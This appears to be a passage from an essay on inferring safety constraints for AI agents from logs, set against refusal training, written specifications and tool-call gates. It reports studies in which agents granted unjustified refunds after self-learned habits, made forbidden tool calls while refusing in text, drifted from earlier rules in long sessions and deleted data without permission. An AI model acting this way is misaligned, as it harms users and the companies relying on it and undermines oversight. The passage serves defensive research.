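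Of the 16 models tested, GPT-5.2-pro did best, passing 48.3% of scenarios. It met 72.7% of the individual criteria on average, so many of its failures were partial. On the 56 scenarios involving catastrophic risks, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate, at 50%.

These figures don't mean that models miss half of all unstated limits. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised scenarios until a model failed and discarded any that every model passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user a question, which would often be sensible. Many of the criteria, such as turning on larger text for someone with poor eyesight, are unstated goals rather than prohibitions. Much stronger models have appeared since, although newer versions did not always do better within the study. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, GPT-5.1 20.5% and GPT-5.2 33.7%.

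The causes of failure are more useful for rule design. In 156 partly successful runs, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter found that agents often acted without looking up relevant facts, left related settings unchanged, or didn't check whether a change should be temporary. An agent may be able to state that it shouldn't delete the only copy of a file and still not check for a backup. A constraint that forbids deletion until the agent has checked for one would help, even though it adds no new information.

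An inferred rule is worth having only if it prevents violations that the model would otherwise commit. To measure this, a company can run its current agent on held-out tasks with and without the rule. Suppose the agent commits 20 violations on its own in 1,000 tasks where a violation would be convenient, and the rule stops 12 of them while blocking 30 acceptable calls. The benefit is those 12 prevented violations, even if the rule catches 98% of the violations that an engineer wrote for the test. The agent's own violations are likely to be less obvious than the engineer's, so the rule may catch a smaller share of them.

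If the agent commits no violations in those 1,000 tasks, its true rate is probably below 0.3%. An inferred rule can then prevent at most about 3 violations per 1,000 such tasks. That justifies false blocks only if each violation would be very harmful. Inferred rules are most likely to reduce violations when they cover local requirements that no model could predict, such as which of two similar accounts may receive refunds.

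### Operators who break the rules and policies that change

All these tests assume that the log reflects the current rules, but competent operators sometimes break them. Scobee and Sastry's method discards a constraint after one violation, so an engineer working with real logs has to allow for slips. Let $v$ be the rate at which operators break the rule when it exists, and $p$ the rate at which they would take the action without a rule. After $k$ such actions in $n$ opportunities, the factor in favour of the rule is

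$$\left(\frac{v}{p}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-v}{1-p}\right)^{n-k}.$$

With $v$ at 1%, $p$ at 5% and 200 opportunities, a log with no violations favours the rule by a factor of about 3,800. Three violations reduce the factor to 27, which is still useful evidence. Ten violations favour the absence of a rule by nearly 4,000 to 1. But if operators break a rule as often as they would take the action without it, the factor is always 1, and we can learn that the rule exists only from a person or a written policy.

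Policy changes can make actions that were allowed at the time look like slips. Suppose a firm bans override refunds on 1 May, after operators had made 40 of them since January. A learner that pools the whole year will treat those 40 refunds as strong evidence against the ban. If the firm instead relaxes a rule, the learner will treat months of earlier restraint as evidence for a prohibition that no longer exists. The engineer should date every event, look for sudden changes in behaviour, and infer the rule only from records made under the current policy, even though this leaves fewer records to learn from.

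Agents that store their own experience have trouble discarding old information. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a benchmark of long-term memory in personal assistants, examined 25 faulty recommendations by the best-performing memory agent. Outdated information that the agent should have forgotten caused 16 of them.

### Logs that agents have contaminated

As agents take over more work, they will produce more of the logs, which may contain habits that nobody chose. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that stored its past actions and the ratings it received. The agent was stable until about round 60 of 100, when its safety suddenly collapsed. Shortly before, it had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and it began to associate refunds with good ratings. An inference method given this agent's later sessions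 as demonstrations would find many unjustified refunds and infer that no rule forbade them.

Shao and colleagues also gave leading models histories in which the most successful past actions went against the interests of users or the company. The models followed these precedents in 71.8% of cases on average. They never chose such actions without the histories. Telling them to treat memories as references rather than rules reduced the figure to 51.4%.

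Even stored experience from harmless work can weaken an agent's restraint. In another of Shao and colleagues' tests, after a coding agent accumulated strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, found that restraint also weakened in all seven models they tested. On one set of harmful browser tasks, GPT-4o carried out 37% before it had stored any experience and 50% after it had stored experience from harmless tasks only. When they replaced the stored experience with extra instructions of the same length, the rate was 38%, so a longer prompt doesn't explain the increase.

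Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to successful records mostly showing how to complete a task and very little about when to stop. Retrieving more of these records made agents less safe. Adding records of refusals helped, but the agents also refused more harmless requests. Both studies gave the experience directly to an agent instead of inferring prohibitions from it. Still, the records have the same gap as any log of only permitted actions, and an agent that learns from them may produce new records that show even less restraint.

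Deleting a faulty rule may not remove its influence. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call error reproduction, in which a stored rule shapes an agent's actions, the log records those actions, and a later round of inference derives the same rule from the log. They found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with this cycle, but these don't show that one caused the other. They propose keeping the records but writing new guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. On simulated household tasks, one model succeeded 96.0% of the time with this method and 84.7% with stored rules. But bad records can still influence the new guidance, and a prohibition that the system rewrites for every task would be hard to test or audit.

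Logs are especially misleading about a prohibition that is already enforced, because enforcement produces the data that appears to confirm it. Suppose a company mistakenly bans refunds to new cards and a gate enforces the ban for six months. The log will contain no such refunds, so a naive method will find perfect support for the ban, even though the gate left no opportunity to issue them.

To prevent this, each record should include the date, whether a person or an agent acted, and which rules and gates were in force. When the engineer re-examines a rule, sessions that ran under it shouldn't count as evidence for it. Evidence can instead come from earlier sessions, from test runs with the rule switched off, or from asking the payments team about a refund that the gate blocked.

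## How inferred constraints differ from refusal training and written specifications

Few of the limits on a working agent are inferred from logs. The developer has already trained the model to decline certain requests and to follow a written description of good behaviour, and the company that deploys it usually adds its own policy. Inferring constraints is worthwhile only if it covers something that this training and these policies leave out.

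Constraints differ in where their content comes from and where they take effect, and comparisons between the approaches often mix up the two. The content can come from behaviour, examples of refusals or a written text. The constraint can take effect in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), in its context (the text it reads during a session) or at a gate (a check outside the model that allows or blocks tool calls).

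Suppose an IT department asks an agent to free 200 GB on a nearly full server. The largest folder holds 300 GB of database backups. A nightly job is supposed to copy them to a second site, but it has failed every night since the department set it up last year and nobody has noticed, so the folder holds the company's only backups. The agent is about to delete the folder. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites news reports of similar accidents, in which AI tools deleted emails, files and a production database without permission.

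A rule against deleting the only copy of a backup could come from any of the three sources and take effect in any of the three places:

| Source of the content | In the weights | In the context | At a gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Train the model on sessions in which administrators looked for a second copy first | Put a rule inferred from those sessions in the system prompt | Block deletions that break the inferred rule |
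| Examples of refusals | Train the model to decline requests to destroy data | Show the model a few such refusals at the start of the session | Train a separate classifier on the refusals and let it stop calls |
| Written text | Train the model on a specification that covers irreversible actions | Put the company's backup policy in the system prompt | Turn the backup policy into code that checks every deletion |

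AgentGuardian, AutoSpec and VEPA derive most of their rules from recorded behaviour and can enforce them at a gate outside the model, while ordinary refusal training adjusts the model's weights using examples of refusals. If one of these gates outperformed refusal training in a test, the difference could come from the source of its rules or from enforcing them outside the model.

### Refusal training

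Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests. Developers collect harmful and harmless requests, pair the harmful ones with refusals and the harmless ones with helpful answers, and adjust the model's weights to make those responses more likely. Without the harmless requests, the model would see only refusals and learn to refuse everything.

The trigger for a refusal is usually something in the request. A request for working ransomware is harmful whatever files are on the server. The request to free disk space is harmless, and refusing it would be a mistake, because the agent only needs to leave one folder alone and find the space elsewhere. The harm arises many steps later, in a delete command that looks like thousands of legitimate ones, and it depends on a fact about the second site that nobody mentioned. A model can't learn much about avoiding this kind of harm from examples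 of refused requests.

A model that refuses a harmful request in text may still make forbidden tool calls. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models of early 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on harmful requests in six regulated fields such as finance and medicine. In one pharmaceutical case, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols but also called tools to query clinical data and export documents, using forbidden settings. Roughly 4,500 of the harmful-request runs used a system prompt that told the model to verify authorisation before every call. In 219 of these, or about 5%, the model refused in text but made a forbidden call anyway.

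The scoring makes some of these cases look worse than they are. Cartagena and Teixeira judged the text by the model's last message, after all tool calls had finished, and in four of the six fields they counted any call to a data tool as forbidden. A model that looked up a record and then declined to share it would therefore count as a failure. That failure is fairly mild when the call only reads data, but refusing after the call is useless when the call has already deleted backups.

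Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often models that refuse a harmful request in chat also refuse it when they have tools. They wrote matched versions of each request, one for plain chat and others for a model with tools. The last three columns give the share of harmful requests refused in chat that still led to an unsafe tool call.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call, all system prompts | Unsafe call, neutral prompt | Unsafe call, prompt with safety reminders |
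|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% |

With ordinary tool prompts, Command R called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, but all of those calls were unsafe, so the low rate is less reassuring than it looks. None of the five models is near the frontier, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest current agents. The wording also changed along with the tools, because the tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions didn't mention any.

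Comparing refusals with and without tools is also difficult because a chat model may say "I can't access those records" when it simply has no tool for the job. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal only if the model explicitly objects to the harm. A study that counted every "I can't" would overstate how much restraint a model loses when it is given tools.

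Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models. They subtracted the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones, which gave a direction associated with refusal. When tools were available, activations along this direction were weaker in four of the five models, and weaker activation predicted unsafe calls in all five (AUROC 0.76 to 0.86). Restoring the activation to its chat level prevented between 13% and 90% of unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model then made no call at all. The signal could help select calls for a monitor to examine, but it is a crude control, because settings strong enough to nearly eliminate unsafe calls also suppressed harmless ones or degraded the output.

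Refusals trained in text can transfer to tools, though a company can't count on this without testing the agent's actions. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers trained models on plain-text refusals, with no tool calls in the training data. The share of harmful requests that led to a retrieval call fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo-12B, and the harmless behaviour they tested survived. In a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, the rate of harmless calls also dropped, to 81%. The researchers ran each training only once, so these numbers are rough.

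All of these experiments start from a harmful request, which makes them easier than the backup case. *Implicit Intelligence* is closer to that case because its requests are harmless and their limits are unstated. The best model passed fewer than half of the scenarios.

### Written specifications

A specification is a written statement of how a model or agent should behave. It can cover a step the agent takes as easily as a request. For example, the rule "check that another copy exists before you delete a backup" applies whatever the user asked for.

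Developers first used written specifications mainly to generate or grade training examples, so the model never had to learn the text. In late 2024, OpenAI researchers introduced deliberative alignment, which teaches a model its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. A model first answered requests with the relevant rules in its context, writing out which ones applied. The researchers kept the answers that a judge model rated highly, deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the resulting prompts, reasoning and answers, so that it learned to recall the rules without seeing them. They then used reinforcement learning, with a judge that could read the rules, to improve its answers. The main tests still concerned whether to comply with a request.

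OpenAI's general specification is the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) presents it as a public framework for model behaviour and says that more people should be able to understand and help shape AI. OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. According to *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (OpenAI), models that take more consequential actions need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The new version therefore organises its guidance around five values (faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care) and drops most of the detailed rules about style.

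Two of these values apply to the backups. In Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of an action, and care includes following relevant professional norms. Deleting the only backups to make room would clearly fall short of both. But the agent has to find out that they are the only ones and know what a careful administrator does before deleting a backup. No document written for every user of ChatGPT can list the professional norms of every job, so a model instructed to follow them has to learn them elsewhere, possibly from a company's own logs.

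A model's behaviour can also differ from its written specification. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls the old version solid and the new one similar, but objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model or a reader what to do in hard cases. An example about the backups would have this fault if it said that no other copy existed, because in the hard case the agent has to think of checking.

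Anthropic trains its Claude models with a written constitution. The Chinese news report *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (凤凰网, 2026) likens OpenAI's revision of its model guidelines to this approach, which makes the values behind a model's behaviour easier to see. A model that has absorbed either company's document should care about not destroying irreplaceable data, but neither document records that the server's nightly copy has failed.

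A log of past clean-ups could supply the missing check. Suppose that on 40 occasions, administrators could have solved the problem at once by deleting a backup folder that had no second copy, and they never did. If they would have deleted it 20% of the time without a rule against doing so, Scobee and Sastry's formula makes the log about 7,500 times more likely with the rule than without it. But the engineer must have recorded whether a second copy existed, or hundreds of routine deletions of old backups will count against the rule.

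### When the written policy is wrong

The IT department may have a written policy to delete backups older than 30 days when space runs low. Its author assumed that the nightly backup always worked. If every backup in the folder is more than 30 days old, an agent that follows the policy exactly will delete the company's only copies.

*PolicyBank*, by researchers at Google Cloud and the University of Wisconsin–Madison, is about errors of this kind. It distinguishes the specified policy $\pi_{\text{spec}}$, which is what the documents say, from the required policy $\pi_{\text{req}}$, which is what the organisation actually needs. Each policy permits or denies an action $a$ in a state $\sigma$, and the gap between them is the set of cases where they disagree:

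$$\text{Gap} = \{(\sigma, a) : \pi_{\text{spec}}(\sigma,a) \neq \pi_{\text{req}}(\sigma,a)\} .$$

In the server example, the gap between the written policy and correct behaviour includes every deletion of an old backup when no other copy exists. An agent that follows the policy and still does the wrong thing needs a different policy, whereas better reasoning might help an agent that fails to carry out the policy.

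The researchers found their test cases in τ-bench, the set of simulated customer-service tasks. Audits of the benchmark had shown that some of its official answers contradict its policy documents. Normally one would correct the answers. The researchers kept them as the required policy instead and treated the documents as flawed. They sorted the contradictions into three kinds:

| Kind of gap | What the policy says | What the official answer requires |
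|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous scope | Travel insurance covers cancellations for health or weather reasons | Other legitimate unforeseen reasons count too |
| Missing exception | Customers may exchange an item for a different option of the same product | Customers may exchange a defective item for an identical one |
| False dependency | Customers may get compensation for a delay if they complain and want to change or cancel the flight | Customers may get it whether or not they want to change anything |

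Each affected task has three new variants: a simpler one, one with a different customer, and a harder one with distractions, for a total of 21 new airline tasks and 9 new retail tasks.

PolicyBank stores a separate entry for each thing a tool can do, such as "cancel a flight with insurance". The entry states when the rule applies, what the agent must check, who is eligible and what to do. The system improves the entries as follows:

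1. During a conversation, the agent looks up the entries for the action it is considering.
2. After the task, a developer tells the system whether the agent succeeded and explains what it should have done.
3. A second model compares the transcript and the feedback with the stored entries. It then adds an entry, revises one or leaves them alone.

With Gemini 3 Pro as the airline agent, PolicyBank raised success on the new tasks from 1% to 74%. Clarifications written by a person raised it to 90%, so PolicyBank closed 82% of the gap, the best figure in the study. When the agent had to succeed on all four attempts at a task, success was 48% with PolicyBank and 87% with the human clarifications, and PolicyBank closed only 55% of the gap. With Claude Opus 4.5, PolicyBank raised success from 30% to 72% on the airline tasks and from 47% to 78% on the retail tasks. The best competing memory system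 reached 23% with Gemini on the airline tasks. The other two reached only 1% and 2% because they learn from successes and discard the failures that would expose a bad policy.

Much of PolicyBank's success depends on the developer's explanations. With only a pass or a fail after each task, Gemini's success rate was 31%, and it never succeeded on all four attempts. An explanation such as "compensation should be offered regardless of modification intent" is nearly the missing rule itself. Each variant also came immediately after the task that prompted the correction. PolicyBank is therefore good evidence that an agent can store a correction and apply it to similar cases, but weaker evidence that it can work out a rule from behaviour alone.

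One correction was also too broad. After feedback about travel insurance, the stored entry allowed a voluntary cancellation that it should have refused, and only a later failure led the system to distinguish voluntary from unforeseen reasons. The written policy was too strict in all three examples in the table, but the backup policy is too permissive, and a company that relied on failures to discover this could lose its data.

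### Weights, context or gate

A constraint in the weights takes up no room in the context and applies in every session. But a company can't read or edit it, and a new version of the model may not have it. Companies that rent a closed model have little control over it. Most local rules go into the context, usually as a line in the system prompt or in a document that the agent reads at the start of a session.

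Such a rule has to work hours later, after the agent has read a great deal of other text. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, tested this in 4,416 simulated debugging sessions with 12 models. Early in each session, the agent read a file with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about the form of its answers. After between 5 and 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against the rules. Mistral Large 3 produced the clearest decline:

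| Rule | Followed at turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit marker | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| No headers | 100% | 93% | 87% |
| No "however" | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| No first person | 100% | 100% | 97% |

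Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while requirements persist. One plausible reason is that a model that writes "STATUS:" in every answer keeps seeing its own example, while leaving out a bullet point gives it nothing to imitate. But the table supports a narrower conclusion. The two prohibitions that faded badly both forbade things a model would naturally use in a long technical report, and the other three mostly held. Only four models have results for individual rules. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the ban on bullet points also fell, from 60% to 10%, but it included the required audit marker less than half the time throughout. Gemma 4 31B followed every rule in every session without added tools. Nobody has yet run the same test on a rule like "never delete the last backup", which a model has more reason to follow.

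Shen and colleagues tested rules that matter more, using simulated email, finance, file and other tools. In a typical case, a user asks the agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before deleting anything. Dozens of harmless turns later, the user asks the agent to continue the clean-up without repeating the condition. They call a case GHOST when the agent completes the task safely if the user restates the rule, but unsafely if the rule appears only earlier in the conversation.

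SCARBench has 103 scenarios, each tested with a short or long history and with or without a restatement of the rule. With a long history and no restatement, GPT-5.5 completed the task unsafely in 12.4% of runs. Restating the rule reduced this to 1.0%, and so did shortening the history. The strict GHOST rate was 11.5% for GPT-5.5 and between 6.8% and 27.8% for the other models. The long histories contained about 6,000 tokens, far fewer than a real agent would accumulate in a day's work.

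A small risk on each occasion adds up. If an agent ignores a rule on 1% of the occasions when it matters, independently each time, the chance of at least one violation in 100 occasions is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. Restating the rule lowers the 1% but doesn't remove it. Shen and colleagues therefore combined restatement with a gate. Their system extracts rules from the conversation, restates the relevant ones when a task resumes, and checks each proposed action before it runs. If a required step such as asking for approval is missing, the system carries out that step first or blocks the action. They tested the parts separately on Qwen3.5-4B:

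| Protection | Completed safely | Completed unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| Restating the rule | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Gate | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Both | 81.2% | 1.9% |

The gate alone did slightly better than restatement alone, and neither reduced how much work the agent finished. With GPT-5.5, the full system produced no unsafe completions in 515 runs. Because those runs repeat 103 scenarios, the unsafe rate on new scenarios could be as high as 3%.

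Writing safety rules more precisely brought little benefit in *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which tested planners for simulated household robots with rules in plain English, the same rules in temporal logic, and no rules. For the four strongest models, plain English raised the share of safe plans by 4 to 11 percentage points over no rules. Temporal logic added another 0.6 to 2.3 points, and the smaller models gained little or nothing from either. When four models carried out their plans in a more detailed simulator, three had a smaller share of runs that were both safe and successful with temporal logic than with no rules.

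Formal rules were more useful to a checker outside the model. When Zhan and colleagues had a program check each run against the formulas and report any violation to the agent, the share of safe runs rose by 10.8 percentage points. Feedback from a language-model judge raised it by 5.2 points. The judge missed or misidentified the violation in nearly 83% of unsafe runs. The program still depends on a correct translation of each rule into a formula. GPT-5.5's formulas matched the intended meaning only 71% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7's 76%, so a company should test the formulas a model writes from its policy before using them to check an agent.

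*SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) does this translation for whole policy documents. GPT-4o extracts individual rules and rewrites them in temporal logic, and further rounds split vague rules and merge duplicates. The system then checks each of an agent's actions against the rules for that type of action. It identified 90.1% of violated rules, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%. Like AgentGuardian, it enforces its rules at a gate, but it takes them from a written text. It will therefore also enforce mistakes in that text, so given the 30-day backup rule, it would allow the deletion.

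A gate doesn't change what an agent tries to do, either. Cartagena and Teixeira found that models attempted forbidden calls equally often whether or not a gate was blocking them, although the gate reduced leaks of personal data. The gate therefore has to catch every attempt, including a deletion hidden in a script. For the backups, the best arrangement is probably a gate that checks the storage system for a second copy and blocks the deletion if it finds none or gets no answer. The agent's context should also contain the rule, restated whenever a task involves deleting files, so that the agent looks for space elsewhere instead of repeatedly attempting blocked deletions.

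### What each approach does best

Refusal training works best when the harm is visible in the request. Developers don't need a company's logs, or examples of operators declining, to know that an agent shouldn't write ransomware. A refusal also stops the work before the agent has touched anything. Because the developer trains refusal into the model, it protects people even when they deal with a careless company that never wrote a policy.

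One advantage of a specification is that people can read it. Customers, journalists and regulators can object to a sentence in the Model Spec and compare it with what the models do, as Mowshowitz did. A specification can also forbid something that has never happened, give the reason, and set which rule takes priority when two conflict. An inferred constraint has none of these advantages and comes with, at best, a count of opportunities and a list of cases.

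Inference can find constraints that nobody thought to write down. The administrators who always look for a second copy may never have put this habit in a manual, because to them it is part of knowing the job. A developer in another country can't train it into the model, and whoever wrote the backup policy didn't think of it. Inference can also show where daily work differs from the written policy, which is useful even if nobody enforces the inferred rule. It is a poor way to learn about rare catastrophes or matters of principle, which refusal training and written specifications handle well.

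### Common practice and what people ought to do

The most serious objection to inferring constraints is that what people commonly do isn't the same as what they ought to do. At best, the likelihood argument shows that people acted as if something were forbidden. Suppose a support team offers goodwill refunds to a fifth of customers with a certain complaint, but never to those who write in broken English. After 200 such customers, the likelihood ratio would correctly favour a "rule" against refunding them by a factor of more than a billion billion, even though that rule would be discriminatory.

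A learner can also miss a good rule because people keep breaking it. If administrators routinely share a password, their log contains hundreds of accepted violations, and any sensible learning method will leave out the ban on sharing. More data makes both errors worse, because it gives a more precise record of what people do.

A written policy is not always right. In τ-bench, some official answers contradict the policy. Given the same evidence, the benchmark's auditors treated the answers as errors and the policy as correct, while PolicyBank treated the answers as the true requirement and the policy as flawed. At a real airline, only someone with authority over the compensation policy could decide whether to change the document or the practice, and no algorithm can make that decision by counting cases.

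The usual reply is that an inferred rule should be only a proposal until a person approves it. Chen, Kang and Li similarly suggest that experts review and correct the extracted rules. This answers most of the objection, because once the head of IT has approved the backup rule, its authority comes from that approval rather than from the log it was inferred from.

This reply depends on how good the review is, however. Most testers in Anthropic's study let a clearly dangerous command through, and a manager with 300 plausible rules to approve may not do much better. Reviewers also see only the rules that the method proposes, which won't include the ban on sharing passwords, since everybody breaks it. The engineer should therefore run the comparison in both directions, so that the reviewer also gets a list of things that people often do although the written policy forbids them.

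A proposed rule should come with enough information for the reviewer to disagree with it. For the backups, the proposal might read: "Don't delete a backup unless the storage system confirms a second copy. In 40 clean-ups by nine administrators, nobody deleted a backup without that confirmation. The rule would have blocked two deletions last year, both on test servers." The reviewer can then exempt test servers, and should also have to write down a reason for the rule. If nobody can think of one, the rule is probably a habit. An approved rule should go in the written policy as well as the gate, so that the people it affects can read and challenge it.

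The server may fill up before a review is finished. Until somebody decides on the proposed rule, the gate can pause the few deletions that the rule would cover and refer each one to an administrator.
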